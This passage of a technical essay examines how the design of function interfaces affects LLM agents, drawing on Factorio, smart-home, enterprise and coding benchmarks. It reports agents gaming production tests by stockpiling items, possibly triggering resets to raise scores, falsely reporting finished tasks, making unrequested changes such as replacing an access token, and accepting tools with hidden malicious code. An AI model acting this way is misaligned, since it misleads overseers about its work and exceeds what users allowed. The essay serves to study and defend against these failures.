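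When a program passes a snapshot to an action, the server must determine which real machine it refers to. If the server uses the stored position, it may act on the wrong machine. For example, if someone replaced a chest of iron with a chest of copper on the same tile after the snapshot was taken, a program holding the old object would act on the new chest. A permanent identifier for each machine would let the server refuse the call.

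### Scores and errors in 2025

The first tests used models that are now several generations old. In lab-play, the controlled setting, the agent received a stock of machines and had 128 steps to build a factory that made a given product. The 24 products ranged from iron ore, which needs two machines at most, to a late-game item that needs close to 100. For solid products, the factory had to produce 16 items during a 60-second test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, succeeding in 21.9% of its attempts and completing seven of the 24 tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in 16.6% and GPT-4o-mini in 5.2%.

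In Claude's failed programs, 97% of the errors came from the game, such as trying to build on an occupied tile, and 3% were coding errors, such as using a variable that didn't exist. For Gemini 2 Flash, 46% were coding errors. So in early 2025 Claude could write correct calls to a large typed interface, but it had trouble knowing what the factory looked like.

Other figures in the error analysis are less reliable. Failed assertions account for 2% of GPT-4o's errors in one table and a third in another. The main table of failure rates also looks wrong, since for four of the six models the share of failed programs is within half a percentage point of the share of lines that print something. According to the appendix, 42% of Claude's programs failed and only 21% of GPT-4o-mini's, so a low failure rate did not indicate skill. Hopkins and colleagues count each failed assertion as a false belief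 held by the agent. That is only partly right, because the objects are snapshots, and an assertion on an old one can fail while the factory is running well.

Clear types did not stop models from repeating mistakes. GPT-4o once misused the same method for 78 steps in a row and got the same error message each time. When a factory produced too little, agents often checked whether each machine was working but not whether the machines were connected in the right order. The interface may have encouraged this, because a program can check any machine's `status` field in one line, but no field shows that a furnace's output is going to the wrong place. The models may equally have been bad at reasoning about layouts, regardless of the interface.

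Scores rose over the following months. Factorio Learning Environment reported 29.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in May 2025. It also reported that letting the agent backtrack raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.9% to 28.1%. Previously, a program that failed halfway left a half-built factory, and agents spent many steps trying to repair it. With backtracking, the software restored the game to its state before the program ran, and the agent tried an improved version from there. Any such system also has to restore the variables, or the namespace will hold descriptions of machines that no longer exist.

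At NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Hopkins and colleagues presented a version with 33 lab-play tasks instead of 24. For version 0.3.0, they tested the strongest models of September 2025 and report the first successes in the harder half of the tasks. They reported results over eight attempts at each task, so these aren't directly comparable with the earlier averages. Claude Opus 4.1 made errors at 23% of steps, GPT-5 at 25% and Grok 4 at 41%. Claude's errors followed the same pattern as before. None of Opus 4.1's errors were in its Python syntax, and 97.7% were of a kind that the developers attribute to an inaccurate picture of the game. Invalid Python still accounted for a surprisingly high 21% of GPT-5's errors.

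Models also rarely extended the interface. They could define functions that lasted for the rest of the episode, but of the September models only Gemini 2.5 Pro did so regularly. The others kept combining the supplied methods from scratch.

### Testing the objects themselves

These scores don't measure how much typed objects helped. Every model used the same types, so the scores compare models, and an agent that scored 21.9% might have scored 10% or 25% with plain text. The agents also had a manual of common patterns with worked code, which would have helped with any kind of return value. The backtracking comparison kept the model fixed, but it changed how agents recovered from errors without changing the objects.

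Rai's test without notes on returned values comes closer, because only the notes changed. It shows the value of knowing the fields beforehand, but not whether an object with 15 fields is better than one with five, or whether a typed object is better than a dictionary with the same labels.

An experiment on those questions would run the same model on the same tasks with several versions of each return value, such as a sentence, a dictionary, a short typed object and a full one. All versions should contain the same information unless the experiment is varying the amount. The experiment should also count assertions that fail only because the object is out of date, since richer snapshots have more fields that can become outdated. For Factorio, a reasonable guess is that typed objects would save many turns but would not prevent most spatial mistakes, since the example program with the misplaced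 chest already had every type right.

### Outside the 23 methods

In version 0.3.0, agents sometimes used only the documented methods to meet production targets in a way the developers had not wanted. They carried materials between machines themselves and stockpiled items in chests instead of building a complete production line. In a short test, this can look like steady production. The evaluation limits the trick by making the agent leave its factory alone for 60 seconds before checking the output. Hopkins and colleagues expect that higher targets would make it impossible.

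Agents could also use Python's standard library, so their programs were not limited to the game methods. Hopkins and colleagues say an agent might cheat to raise its score through the Python interface or the game engine, but they saw no direct example of either. They did see agents occasionally trigger a reset of the game, although none of the 23 methods resets anything. Factorio Learning Environment's *Environment Overview* lists `reset` as a method of the environment, the software that wraps the game and runs the agent's code. The paper does not explain how agents triggered the reset, and the cause may have been a software fault rather than a program using something outside the documented interface.

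A reset could help an agent whose factory is beyond repair. After failing to find any coal or stone, GPT-4o-mini printed 234 more requests for a reset, which had no effect because `print` only produces text. An agent in training might learn to cause resets if they raised its reward. Hopkins and colleagues warn developers who work with the environment about this, and note that they themselves had applied little optimisation pressure.

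## How many primitives to offer, and how much each should do

Most of Factorio's 23 methods do one small thing, such as placing a machine or turning it. Hopkins and colleagues could have designed them differently. The first line below uses their method, and the other two use invented ones:

```python
place_entity(Prototype.IronChest, position=drill.drop_position)
build_mine(Resource.IronOre)
factory(action="place", entity="iron-chest", x=-11.5, y=17.5)
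```

With small primitives like `place_entity`, the model has to choose among many functions and get many calls right. A larger primitive like `build_mine` sets up the drill, the chest and the power supply in one call. A program that uses it can't put the chest on top of the drill, but every mine it builds will have the layout the designer chose.

`factory` merges all the methods under one name, but each call does no more work than before. The model still chooses an operation, now through an argument, and the single function has to accept the arguments of every operation. Merging therefore shortens the list of functions but, unlike bundling, doesn't change the interface's granularity. Experiments on granularity often change both the number of functions and the amount of work each call does.

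### From eight functions to one in a smart home

*MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) contains 81 tasks for simulated equipment in nine fields, including farming, warehouses and healthcare. Each field has four interfaces to the same underlying operations. Nine models small enough to run on a local machine, with 268 million to 20.9 billion parameters, attempted every task three times with each interface, for a total of 8,748 runs. The models made single tool calls and did not write programs.

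One task asks the agent to secure a house for the night. The agent should put the living room in night mode, lock all the doors, start the cameras recording with night vision, check the front-door sensor, review recent events, and create a rule that sounds the alarm if a door opens after 11 pm. The length of the reference solution depends on the interface:

| Functions offered | Calls needed | One of the calls |
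|---|---|---|
| 8, one per operation | 8 | `set_device(device_id="DV003", settings=...)` |
| 4, one per kind of task | 3 | `set_room_mode(location="living room", mode="night")` |
| 2, one to read and one to change things | 5 | `smart_home_control(action="set_mode", ...)` |
| 1 | 5 | `smart_home(action="set_mode", ...)` |

The three calls in the second row set the room mode, get the front door's status and create the alarm rule. None of them explicitly locks a door or starts a camera. Night mode presumably does both, in which case the designer decided in advance what securing a house means. An agent asked to leave the back door open for a late guest would need another function. If night mode doesn't cover the locks and cameras, the short solution leaves out part of the task.

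Across all nine fields, the interfaces with four functions did best:

| Functions offered | Tasks completed | Expected arguments correct | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Four functions beat the finest interface by about 7 percentage points and the single function by about 13. The paper's headline figures, 16.4% and 33.6%, are the same gains in relative terms. Eight of the nine models did best with four functions, while Mistral-Nemo did slightly better with the finest interface. With only one function, models often reported that they had finished when they had done nothing, or used tool names from their training.

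Paschalides and colleagues conclude that moderate consolidation helps models write correct arguments. They count every argument of a missing call as wrong, so some of that gain probably comes from shorter solutions. The best model averaged only 3.7 calls per task, and the second best averaged 2.0. An agent that stops after two calls misses most of an eight-call solution but only a third of a three-call one.

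The completion measure also seems lenient. Llama 3.2 completed 58% of its tasks with 29% of the expected arguments correct, so its successful runs matched at most half of those arguments on average. The claim that a 3.2-billion-parameter model with the right interface beats a 20.9-billion-parameter one with the wrong interface has little to do with interfaces. Llama 3.2, the smaller model, averaged 58% across all four interfaces, while GPT-OSS reached only 44% with its best one. Over half of GPT-OSS's runs ended in errors, mostly because it produced malformed calls.

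*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) also reports harm from too much merging, in a test of nine models on interfaces with between 0.07 and 10.6 times the original number of functions. Splitting functions into smaller ones made little difference, but merging them completely reduced success by a median of 19 percentage points.

The advantage of four functions over eight or ten is less certain to carry over to code-writing agents, because a program can make all eight smart-home calls in one turn. This should remove much of the penalty for a long solution.

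### Thirty functions or five hundred

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *MM-ToolSandBox* with much stronger models, which wrote Python programs. Their benchmark simulates 16 applications and has 258 tasks that involve reading images, such as adding an event to a calendar from a photographed poster. The researchers regrouped the full interface of 511 functions into smaller interfaces of 276, 165 and 30 functions with the same functionality. Success rates varied slightly, with no clear pattern.

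The number of steps did change, but in different directions for different models. Qwen 3.5-397B took 50.4 steps per task with 511 functions, 45.5 with 165 and 61.4 with 30. GPT-5.4 took 27.8 steps with 511 functions and 23.3 with 30.

This was a fairly insensitive test of granularity. The agents looked up functions with a search tool, so they never had to read all 511 descriptions at once. About half of the strongest models' failures came from misreading an image, which regrouping the functions would not fix.

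It also contradicts the 19-point loss less than it first appears to. Thirty is about a seventeenth of 511, a reduction close to the most extreme merging in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*. But 30 functions for 16 applications still leave about two names per application, so the model can tell roughly what a function is for from its name, which it can't do when there is only one function.

### One request function against a curated set

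In 2024 the evidence favoured commands designed specifically for models. John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-agent, a software-repair system that gave its model such commands for searching, viewing and editing files. Paschalides and colleagues cite it as evidence that a purpose-built interface can perform substantially better than a generic one. By 2026 this advantage had largely disappeared for coding agents. Yang, Yu and Desell found that Claude Code and Codex repaired software about as well with a single tool that runs code as with their usual set of tools.

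Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on business software in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*. They used 729 tasks on three platforms: ServiceNow, which handles IT support and is made by the researchers' employer; GitLab, which hosts software projects; and ERPNext, which manages orders and accounts. One agent could call functions from publicly available MCP servers, with 83 for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and seven for ERPNext. Another had a terminal, where it could write and run any command.

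To test whether the terminal itself mattered, the researchers gave another agent a single function, `api_call(method, path, body, query)`. The function sends any request the agent writes to the platform's API, the interface other software uses to control the platform.

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cost per task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated functions | 32.9% | $0.51 | 39.2% | $0.58 |
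| Terminal | 72.7% | $0.56 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| One request function | 73.5% | $0.15 | 79.2% | $0.25 |

The request function closed the whole gap, at a lower cost than either alternative. Much of the difference comes from missing functions, although Bechard and colleagues attribute it to granularity. The ServiceNow server, for instance, had no function for ordering from the catalogue or reading a dashboard chart, and such omissions made 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks impossible. On the 444 tasks that the curated functions could in principle handle, Sonnet's gap between curated functions and terminal shrank from 40 points to 21.

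The researchers attribute the rest to missing arguments. A function for creating an incident report might accept a handful of fields when the platform accepts dozens. A version that accepted all of them would do the same amount of work per call, so this isn't a problem of granularity either. The researchers did not extend the servers they tested, and they acknowledge that a more complete one could narrow the gap. Their results are good evidence against incomplete interfaces, which may well be the most common kind, but weak evidence against small functions.

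Much like `smart_home`, `api_call` does one small operation per call and takes the operation as an argument. It may have done so much better than `smart_home` because models had learned about these platforms' APIs in training, whereas they had never seen `smart_home`. A company's private system would not have that advantage.

For larger jobs, the terminal still has the usual advantages of programs over single calls. A code-writing agent has the same advantages if the designer provides `api_call` as a function its programs can use.

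### How much depends on the model

The evidence is mixed on whether strong models can do without a curated interface. Small local models did badly with a single function, while the Claude models did well with one. But within MCP-GRANITE, moving to four functions brought relative gains of 17.7% for models below 8 billion parameters and 15.0% for larger ones. This difference is small, and the models also differed in how they were trained and compressed.

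Bechard and colleagues repeated their main comparison with two mid-sized open models. Gemma-4-31B completed 46.1% of tasks with a terminal and 23.4% with the curated functions, and Qwen-3.6-27B completed 54.5% and 31.9%. The gap was about 23 points for both, compared with 35 to 40 for the four frontier models. So stronger models gain more from a general interface, but even these weaker models did better with one. The researchers did not test either with `api_call` alone, and both are larger than any model in MCP-GRANITE.

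Model strength therefore probably explains part of the disagreement, but missing functions explain at least as much. The four interfaces in MCP-GRANITE all covered the same operations, as did the four versions in MM-ToolSandBox, but the business-software study compared an incomplete set of functions with complete access. A direct test would run MCP-GRANITE's four interfaces with a frontier model, once with single calls and once with programs.

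What goes into each function also matters. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* reports that, with the number of functions held constant, interfaces that grouped related operations consistently did better than ones that grouped them at random. For agents that operate web pages, *The Tool Illusion* (2026) recommends using functions for fixed sequences of page operations and leaving the agent to plan and to handle anything that depends on understanding the page. By that rule, one function should lock every door, but the agent should decide whether the evening's events look suspicious.

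A designer could offer both small and large functions, but then the agent has to choose between them. According to *CIPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to make this choice, the better size depends on the state of the task. Models trained by ordinary methods did not switch between sizes at the right moments. Large functions that bundle smaller ones can also leave the agent with many overlapping options.

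### What each design leaves possible

The number of functions is a poor guide to how much harm a program can do. `smart_home` permits everything that the eight single-purpose functions do, so merging them removes no harmful programs. Bundling actions into fixed combinations can remove some. If `set_room_mode` were the only way to control the locks and cameras, and no mode combined open doors with cameras off, then no program could produce that combination within one room.

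A narrow, curated set of primitives limits the harm a program can do, because the program can only use the operations on the list. The ERPNext server, for example, could create, read and update records but not delete them. This made ten of the benchmark's tasks impossible, which counts against the agent's score, but a company might want that restriction. The protection is partial, since an agent that can update a record may be able to overwrite everything in it. Curated functions also limit the arguments a program can pass, and they leave a log that a person can read without interpreting shell commands.

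One function that is too general can undo this. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent with curated functions had no function for the data it needed, so it created and ran a script on the platform's server. Such a script can do anything the agent's account is allowed to do. Bechard and colleagues note that this workaround was also harder to audit than the request it replaced.

There is a case for offering one general tool and placing the limits outside the program. The agent would run in a sandbox that can reach only the platform, under an account with a restricted role, or with read-only access if the job is to look things up. A proxy, a program that passes requests on, would hold the password, log each request and refuse any that aren't allowed. The designer then doesn't have to foresee every task, and the limits apply whatever program the model writes.

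The program can still do anything those limits allow. An account that can create one purchase order can usually create a thousand. If the designer adds a list of permitted requests and values to the proxy, that list is in effect a curated interface again, enforced where the program can't tamper with it. The researchers did not test these safeguards, and in their experiments the agent could read the login credentials.

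They did check whether the agents' requests would make unwanted changes. The terminal agent tried to change something on 73.0% of tasks, compared with 47.4% for the agent with curated functions. Much of this was retrying, and the platforms refused 31% of the terminal agent's attempts. On tasks that only asked for information, the terminal agent made unrequested changes in 9 of 465 runs, and the agent with curated functions did so in 2 of 466. One such task was to read an access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token instead.

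These rates are low, but the tasks were short and nobody was trying to mislead the agents. They are also a poor measure of severity, because the researchers examined requests and not the final state of the platforms. For many jobs, the best compromise may be a general function for reading and a few narrow ones for changes that are hard to reverse. Even then, broad read access is safe only if the agent can't send what it reads to the wrong place.

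### Functions the agent writes for itself

Agents can also add to an interface after the designer has finished. An early example is Voyager, a Minecraft agent that stored its working programs in a skill library, each with a plain-language description. For a new task, it retrieved the programs whose descriptions fitted best, and the new program could call them. A program for mining iron could then call the program for making a pickaxe in one line. Without the library, the agent's progress levelled off in the later stages of the game.

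Bechard and colleagues let their terminal agent keep notes and scripts between tasks. With Sonnet 4.6, its success rate rose from 72.7% to 76.1% and the average cost fell from $0.56 to $0.38. The agent wrote 38 files, which mostly recorded step-by-step procedures, the names of awkward fields and mistakes to avoid. The size of the gain is uncertain because the agent attempted the tasks only once, in a fixed order.

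A saved function combines existing primitives, so it doesn't let a program do anything new, but it makes some programs much shorter, and an agent is therefore more likely to write them. It also remains available after the task it was written for. In the greenhouse, an agent might save a function that opens the valve for 90 seconds whenever a bed is dry. That was right for the tomatoes, but a later program could call it on a tray of seedlings. A person reviewing that program would see only the function's name unless they looked up its code.

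*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this kind of reuse goes wrong. It tested agents on 25 pairs of similar tasks, each pair aimed at a known type of security flaw. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a function, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. In the second task, the same job could be dangerous because the archive might contain files designed to end up outside that folder. A language model judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely.

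Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks were unsafe. In about half of these cases, the saved function contained the flaw. In the rest, the function was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. The unsafe rate ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The paper's introduction gives the average as over 76%, which doesn't match its table.

The study shows that a function that worked once, on a harmless task, can easily be unsafe for the next one. The 65.5% figure doesn't measure how much saving functions adds to the risk, because an agent writing new code for the second task might make the same mistakes. With 25 cases per model, the differences between models mean little, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's low rate is harder to trust because it was also the judge. The models are also at least a year old.

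In one of the researchers' examples, an agent wrote a function to find personal details in customer data, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. With no attacker involved, it later used the function to anonymise medical records and left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

Agents that take functions from other people also risk taking in malicious code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Six models refused in only 0.27% to 7.28% of cases. When told to assess safety first, Qwen3-235B refused in 69.0% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 68.5%, so both still accepted nearly a third.

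For functions that agents write themselves, the researchers propose scanning the code before it enters the library and having a second model check each reuse in its new context. They have tested neither measure. The reuse check matters more for flaws like the one in the medical records case, because the function was adequate for the customer data and there would have been no reason to reject it when it was first scanned.

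## Documentation, type signatures and error messages

A model usually calls a function without having read its code. It relies on the function's name, type signature and docstring, and after a failed call, on the error message too. If none of these includes a fact the model needs, the model has to guess.

### One function, documented badly and well

Suppose the greenhouse designer adds a function that puts liquid fertiliser into a bed's water line. A hurried first version might look like this:

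```python
def feed(bed, amount):
    """Feed the bed."""
```

A more careful version has a better name, types and a longer docstring:

```python
def add_fertiliser(bed: Bed, millilitres: int) -> Dose:
    """Add liquid fertiliser to one bed's water line.

    millilitres: from 10 to 200.
    Requires: soil moisture of at least 0.3, because
        fertiliser burns roots in dry soil.
    Returns: a Dose. Its field millilitres_added is lower
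        than the amount requested if the tank ran out.
    Every call adds another dose. After a Timeout, check
        last_dose(bed) before calling again.

    Example:
        if read_moisture(bed) >= 0.3:
            dose = add_fertiliser(bed, millilitres=50)
            print(dose.millilitres_added)
    """
```

Each addition makes a particular wrong program less likely:

| Program based on the first version | What goes wrong | What helps in the second |
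|---|---|---|
| `feed("tomatoes", 50)` | the call fails, because the function needs a `Bed` | the type `Bed` |
| `feed(bed, 0.05)` | the model meant litres | the name `millilitres` and the range |
| `feed(bed, 50)` on dry soil | the roots burn | the precondition and the example |
| `if feed(bed, 50): print("Fed")` | it prints "Fed" even if the tank was empty, because Python treats most objects as true | the note on the returned value |
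| a loop that repeats `feed` after every error | the bed may get several doses | the note on repeated calls |

A program can still put 200 millilitres on a dry bed. To prevent that, `add_fertiliser` would have to read the moisture itself and refuse.

Many agents work from something closer to the first version. *DOCSCHISEL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of 24,955 tools in 14 research collections. Every collection gave each tool a name and a purpose, but only five gave return types and only two gave conditions for calling the tool. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to grade the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers, and found at least one flaw in 97.1% of them and an unclear purpose in 56%.

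### What better descriptions achieve

Hasan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a real function that looks up old share prices. Its description told callers to use either `period` or "start and end", but did not list start and end as arguments or give a date format. In their scenario, a user asks what happened around last March and the model fetches several years of prices. A revised description lists `start_date` and `end_date` with the format yyyy-mm-dd, and the model then requests only the dates it needs.

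Hasan and colleagues also had a language model rewrite all the descriptions in a benchmark. Across four models, task success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points and the number of steps rose by a median of 67%. The increase in steps is doubtful because, for three of the models, the "before" results came from the benchmark's original paper, so the runs may have differed in other ways. The only model they ran with both the original and the rewritten descriptions, Qwen3-Next-80B, gained 5.6 points and took 26% fewer steps with the rewritten ones.

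Shorter descriptions sometimes worked better. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 57.5% of the time with the full descriptions and 67.5% with only the purpose and guidelines for use. One guideline gave a warning that a type signature can't express: the share-price function returns the previous day's closing price, so the end date has to be a day later than one would expect. The full version also contained vague machine-written warnings about the function's limitations, which may have confused the model.

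Lu and colleagues added or removed one kind of information in tool documentation at a time. With GPT-4o, adding conditions for calling a tool helped in all three kinds of office task they report, by 0.75 to 11.25 points, and removing return types always hurt. Most other information helped in some settings and hurt in others. For example, labels marking optional arguments helped GPT-4o and GLM-5, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did 7.5 points better without them. A designer therefore has to test documentation with the model that will use it. Lu and colleagues automated this with a system that revises descriptions based on failed runs. On new tasks that used the same tools, it raised success by an average of 96% in relative terms.

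These agents made single tool calls. Return types probably matter more to programs, as Rai's test without notes on returned values suggests.

### Malformed calls and wrong calls

Software can check a call against the documented types and reject it if an argument is missing or has a forbidden value, but it can't detect when a correctly written call is a bad idea. Sigdel and Baral (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*. Their agent had to find faults in a simulated software system, using functions for tasks such as searching logs and reading files.

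The researchers described the functions in prose in one condition and with a strict JSON Schema in another. The last condition used the same schema, but a malformed call also produced a detailed error that identified the faulty field. They generated every version from a single specification, so the prose contained the same facts as the schema. The averages per run were:

| | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
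|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Well-formed calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Well-formed calls that did not help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The schema reduced malformed calls by 31%, but unhelpful calls more than tripled. Part of that increase comes from how calls are counted, because a call rejected as malformed can't also count as unhelpful. Bad calls totaled just under seven per run with either prose or a schema, and the average limit was seven steps. The schema changed the kind of bad call the agent made, but the agent still wasted nearly all its steps in every condition.

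This was a pilot with eight tasks and one very small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Since the model solved none of them, the experiment can't show whether schemas improve success, or whether detailed errors would help a model that can use them.

The shift from malformed to well-formed mistakes would matter more if the functions changed something. A malformed call to `add_fertiliser` normally does nothing, but a well-formed call for the wrong bed fertilises the wrong plants. Better documentation of the arguments could therefore lead an agent with poor judgement to do more harm.

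### Usage examples

A schema also leaves out conventions. In Anthropic's example, a function that creates support tickets takes the due date as text, so the schema accepts both "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024". Sample calls can show which format the system expects. They can also show that a critical bug report needs the reporter's contact details, while a request to update the documentation needs only a title. In Anthropic's internal tests, sample calls raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%.

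*Meta-Tool* (2026) found a larger effect in small models. Five examples raised average performance from 25.5% to 47.0%, while including documentation with the examples added only five more points. However, Hasan and colleagues removed the examples from their rewritten descriptions without a statistically significant loss.

Examples may matter most when the model can't guess the right form of a call. In *Meta-Tool*, examples added 40 points on a database benchmark but only four on shell commands, which the models probably knew from training. Hasan and colleagues also used much larger models than *Meta-Tool* did. Their examples, written by a language model, may have been less informative than calls chosen by someone who knows the system's conventions.

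### Error messages

When a primitive fails, the program can catch the error and continue, or it can stop and leave the model to read the message. An error therefore needs a specific type for the program to test, and text that helps the model decide what to do next. For a bed that is too dry, `Error: operation failed` provides neither. This is better:

```
SoilTooDry: moisture is 0.18, minimum is 0.3.
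No fertiliser was added. Water the bed, then call again.
```

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors by the correct next step. The agent should repeat the call if a service is briefly unavailable, correct an argument if it is empty, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission. Other errors, such as a missing file, have no single correct response.

Without advice, models often responded badly to errors. After a temporary failure, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried the call in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then built software that adds a message after a failed call, repeating the error and recommending a next step. On one benchmark, the added message raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable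 difference on another benchmark.

Woo and colleagues' software had to infer the kind of error mostly from its wording, and a version that received the exact kind did better. A function's designer usually knows the kind already and can include it in the error. Woo and colleagues also found that models behaved differently depending on where the advice appeared in the conversation, so a good message may not be enough.

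Advice in an error message can also steer an agent towards something unsafe. An agent that reads "Permission denied: manager's password required" could start searching for the password, so "Ask the manager to do this" is a safer message.

### The payment that times out

Suppose the agent also pays the greenhouse's suppliers:

```python
try:
    pay(invoice, pounds=400)
except Timeout:
    pay(invoice, pounds=400)
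```

A timeout means that no reply arrived in time. Retrying is correct if the request never reached the bank, but it pays the supplier twice if the bank made the payment and only the reply was lost. The program receives the same error in both cases, and it retries before the model has read the error.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, builds a general argument on this situation. Let h and h′ be two histories, one in which the payment went through and one in which it didn't. Γ(h) is everything the interface shows the agent after history h, and A(h) is the set of next actions that are safe. The agent has a problem when

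```
Γ(h) = Γ(h′)   and   A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅
```

The two histories look identical in text, but no action is safe in both. A more capable model may be better at guessing which history is more likely, but it can't be right in both cases from this information alone.

A designer can solve this by giving the agent more information, for instance through a `payment_status` function, or by making one action safe whether or not the first payment went through. If each payment carries an identifier, as in `pay(invoice, pounds=400, payment_id="inv-881")`, the bank can recognise the second request as a repeat and return the first result without paying again. Programmers call such an operation idempotent. An idempotent operation is usually better than a status check, because a check made just after a timeout may find no payment while the request is still on its way. The `last_dose` check in the fertiliser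 docstring has the same weakness.

Wang tested these and other features with Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each pair of runs had the same model, task, starting state and deliberately introduced difficulty, but a different interface. The averages across the three models were:

| Feature of the interface | Difficulty | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Finds descriptions on demand | up to 1,000 functions | 4,013 fewer tokens, with the right function found about as often |
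| Can resume a call | interrupted connection | recovery up 100 points |
| Keeps a lasting record of the call | the running process loses its memory | recovery up 100 points |
| Recognises repeated requests | lost reply after a completed action | duplicate actions down 56.9 points |
| Checks again before making a change | outdated data or withdrawn permission | unsafe changes down 50.0 points |
| Can verify the outcome | false report of success or failure | wrong final claims down 27.8 points |

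The 100-point results were nearly guaranteed by the test design, since Wang tested each feature on a failure that required it. The effect on duplicates is more informative, because an agent without protection could still avoid paying twice by not retrying. Wang repeated the safety tests with a permanent database and counted nine duplicate actions and three unsafe changes with the weaker interfaces, and none with the stronger ones.

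Some benefits depended on the model. Verification reduced wrong claims by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious about what it reported. It also gained less from the protection against duplicates. Wang deliberately caused every failure, mostly in artificial environments, so the figures don't show how often agents pay twice in practice.

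The case also shows that helpful error text can mislead. Woo and colleagues' standard advice for a temporary failure was that retrying "is expected to succeed". They warn that an agent should follow this advice only when repeating the action is safe, because an action that timed out may still have taken effect.

### Documentation on demand

Thorough documentation takes up a lot of context. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, tool descriptions from five common services use about 55,000 tokens, and Claude gets significantly worse at choosing the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 tools. With a search tool that loads descriptions as needed, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 49% to 74% in Anthropic's internal tests, and Opus 4.5's rose from 79.5% to 88.1%.

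Cloudflare does this on a larger scale. Its API has over 2,500 operations, and describing them as separate tools would take 1.17 million tokens (Matt Carey, 2026, *Code Mode: give agents an entire API in 1,000 tokens*). Cloudflare instead gives the agent two tools, `search` and `execute`, and the agent writes a program for each. A `search` program filters the full description of the API, and an `execute` program sends requests to the API.

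In Carey's example, a user wants to protect a website from floods of malicious traffic. The agent reads the general documentation to find out what kind of protection to use. It then searches for operations whose path contains `/zones/` (Cloudflare's term for a website's domain) and either `firewall/waf` or `rulesets`. The search returns ten operations, each with a one-line summary. Another search finds the values that one of these operations accepts, and an `execute` program lists the existing rules. The example takes four tool calls, and the full description of the API never enters the model's context.

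An agent that searches this way can miss relevant information. Carey's filter would exclude a relevant account-wide rule if its path didn't contain `/zones/`. The program also returned only summaries, so a warning in the full description would not have reached the model. In the greenhouse, a search for "fertiliser" would find `add_fertiliser` but might not find a function for flushing out an overdose. Anthropic lets developers keep selected tools always loaded and recommends this for frequently used ones. It would make sense to also keep functions that stop or undo actions loaded, even if agents rarely need them.

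The agent may also not search at all. *CodeCompass* (2026) gave coding agents a tool that showed how the files in a project depend on each other, and instructed them to call it before any edit. They ignored it in 51 of 88 trials, including all 30 trials on one group of tasks that involved such dependencies. They used it in every trial on another group, where the tool was hardest to do without. The average score was 99.5% in trials where agents used the tool and 80.2% in the others. The agents chose when to use it, so some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks.

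### Undocumented functions and documented examples

An agent can still call a function that the documentation leaves out. In Cloudflare's design, `execute` provides a general request function that accepts any path, so a model that remembers the API from training can use a path that no search has returned. The permissions that the user approves when connecting the agent are what limit its access. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* warns developers that "Code execution does not replace authorization" and advises them to enforce permissions in the code that handles each request.

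The same applies to local functions. Suppose the greenhouse module contains `drain_tank`, which the designer left out of the prompt because it is for maintenance staff. An agent can still find it by listing the module's contents with Python's `dir` function, or by accident, because recent versions of Python respond to some misspelled names by suggesting a similar one. Either way, the agent won't have read any warning about the function. If the designer can't remove it or block access to it, documenting the danger may be safer than hiding the name.

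Descriptions influence which functions an agent chooses. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues found that some edits to a tool's description drastically increased how often models chose it over its competitors. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports increases of up to 260% for well-described servers competing with others that did the same job. Honest designers can use this influence, and so can anyone who wants agents to use a particular tool for other reasons.

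Worked examples probably have a similar influence on how programs combine calls. The example for `add_fertiliser` checks the moisture first, so programs based on it are likely to do the same. They may also copy the 50 millilitres, even for seedlings that need ten. But the example doesn't forbid other combinations of the same calls. A program could check the moisture in every bed once an hour and add another 50 millilitres wherever the soil is damp enough. Each call would follow the documentation, but the plants would get far too much fertiliser.

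## Working out which compositions an interface permits

To work out which programs an agent could write, a designer can start with the type signatures, since one call can use another's result only if it accepts that result's type. For a small interface, this takes a few minutes by hand. Documentation influences which of these programs the agent is likely to write.

### Five primitives and 125 chains

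Suppose an office agent has these five primitives:

```
find_file         Query   → FileRef
read_file         FileRef → Text
summarise         Text    → Text
extract_address   Text    → Address
post              Text    → Receipt
```

A `Query` is a search phrase, and a `FileRef` identifies one of the company's private files. `extract_address` finds a web address in text. `post` publishes text on the company's public website and returns a receipt.

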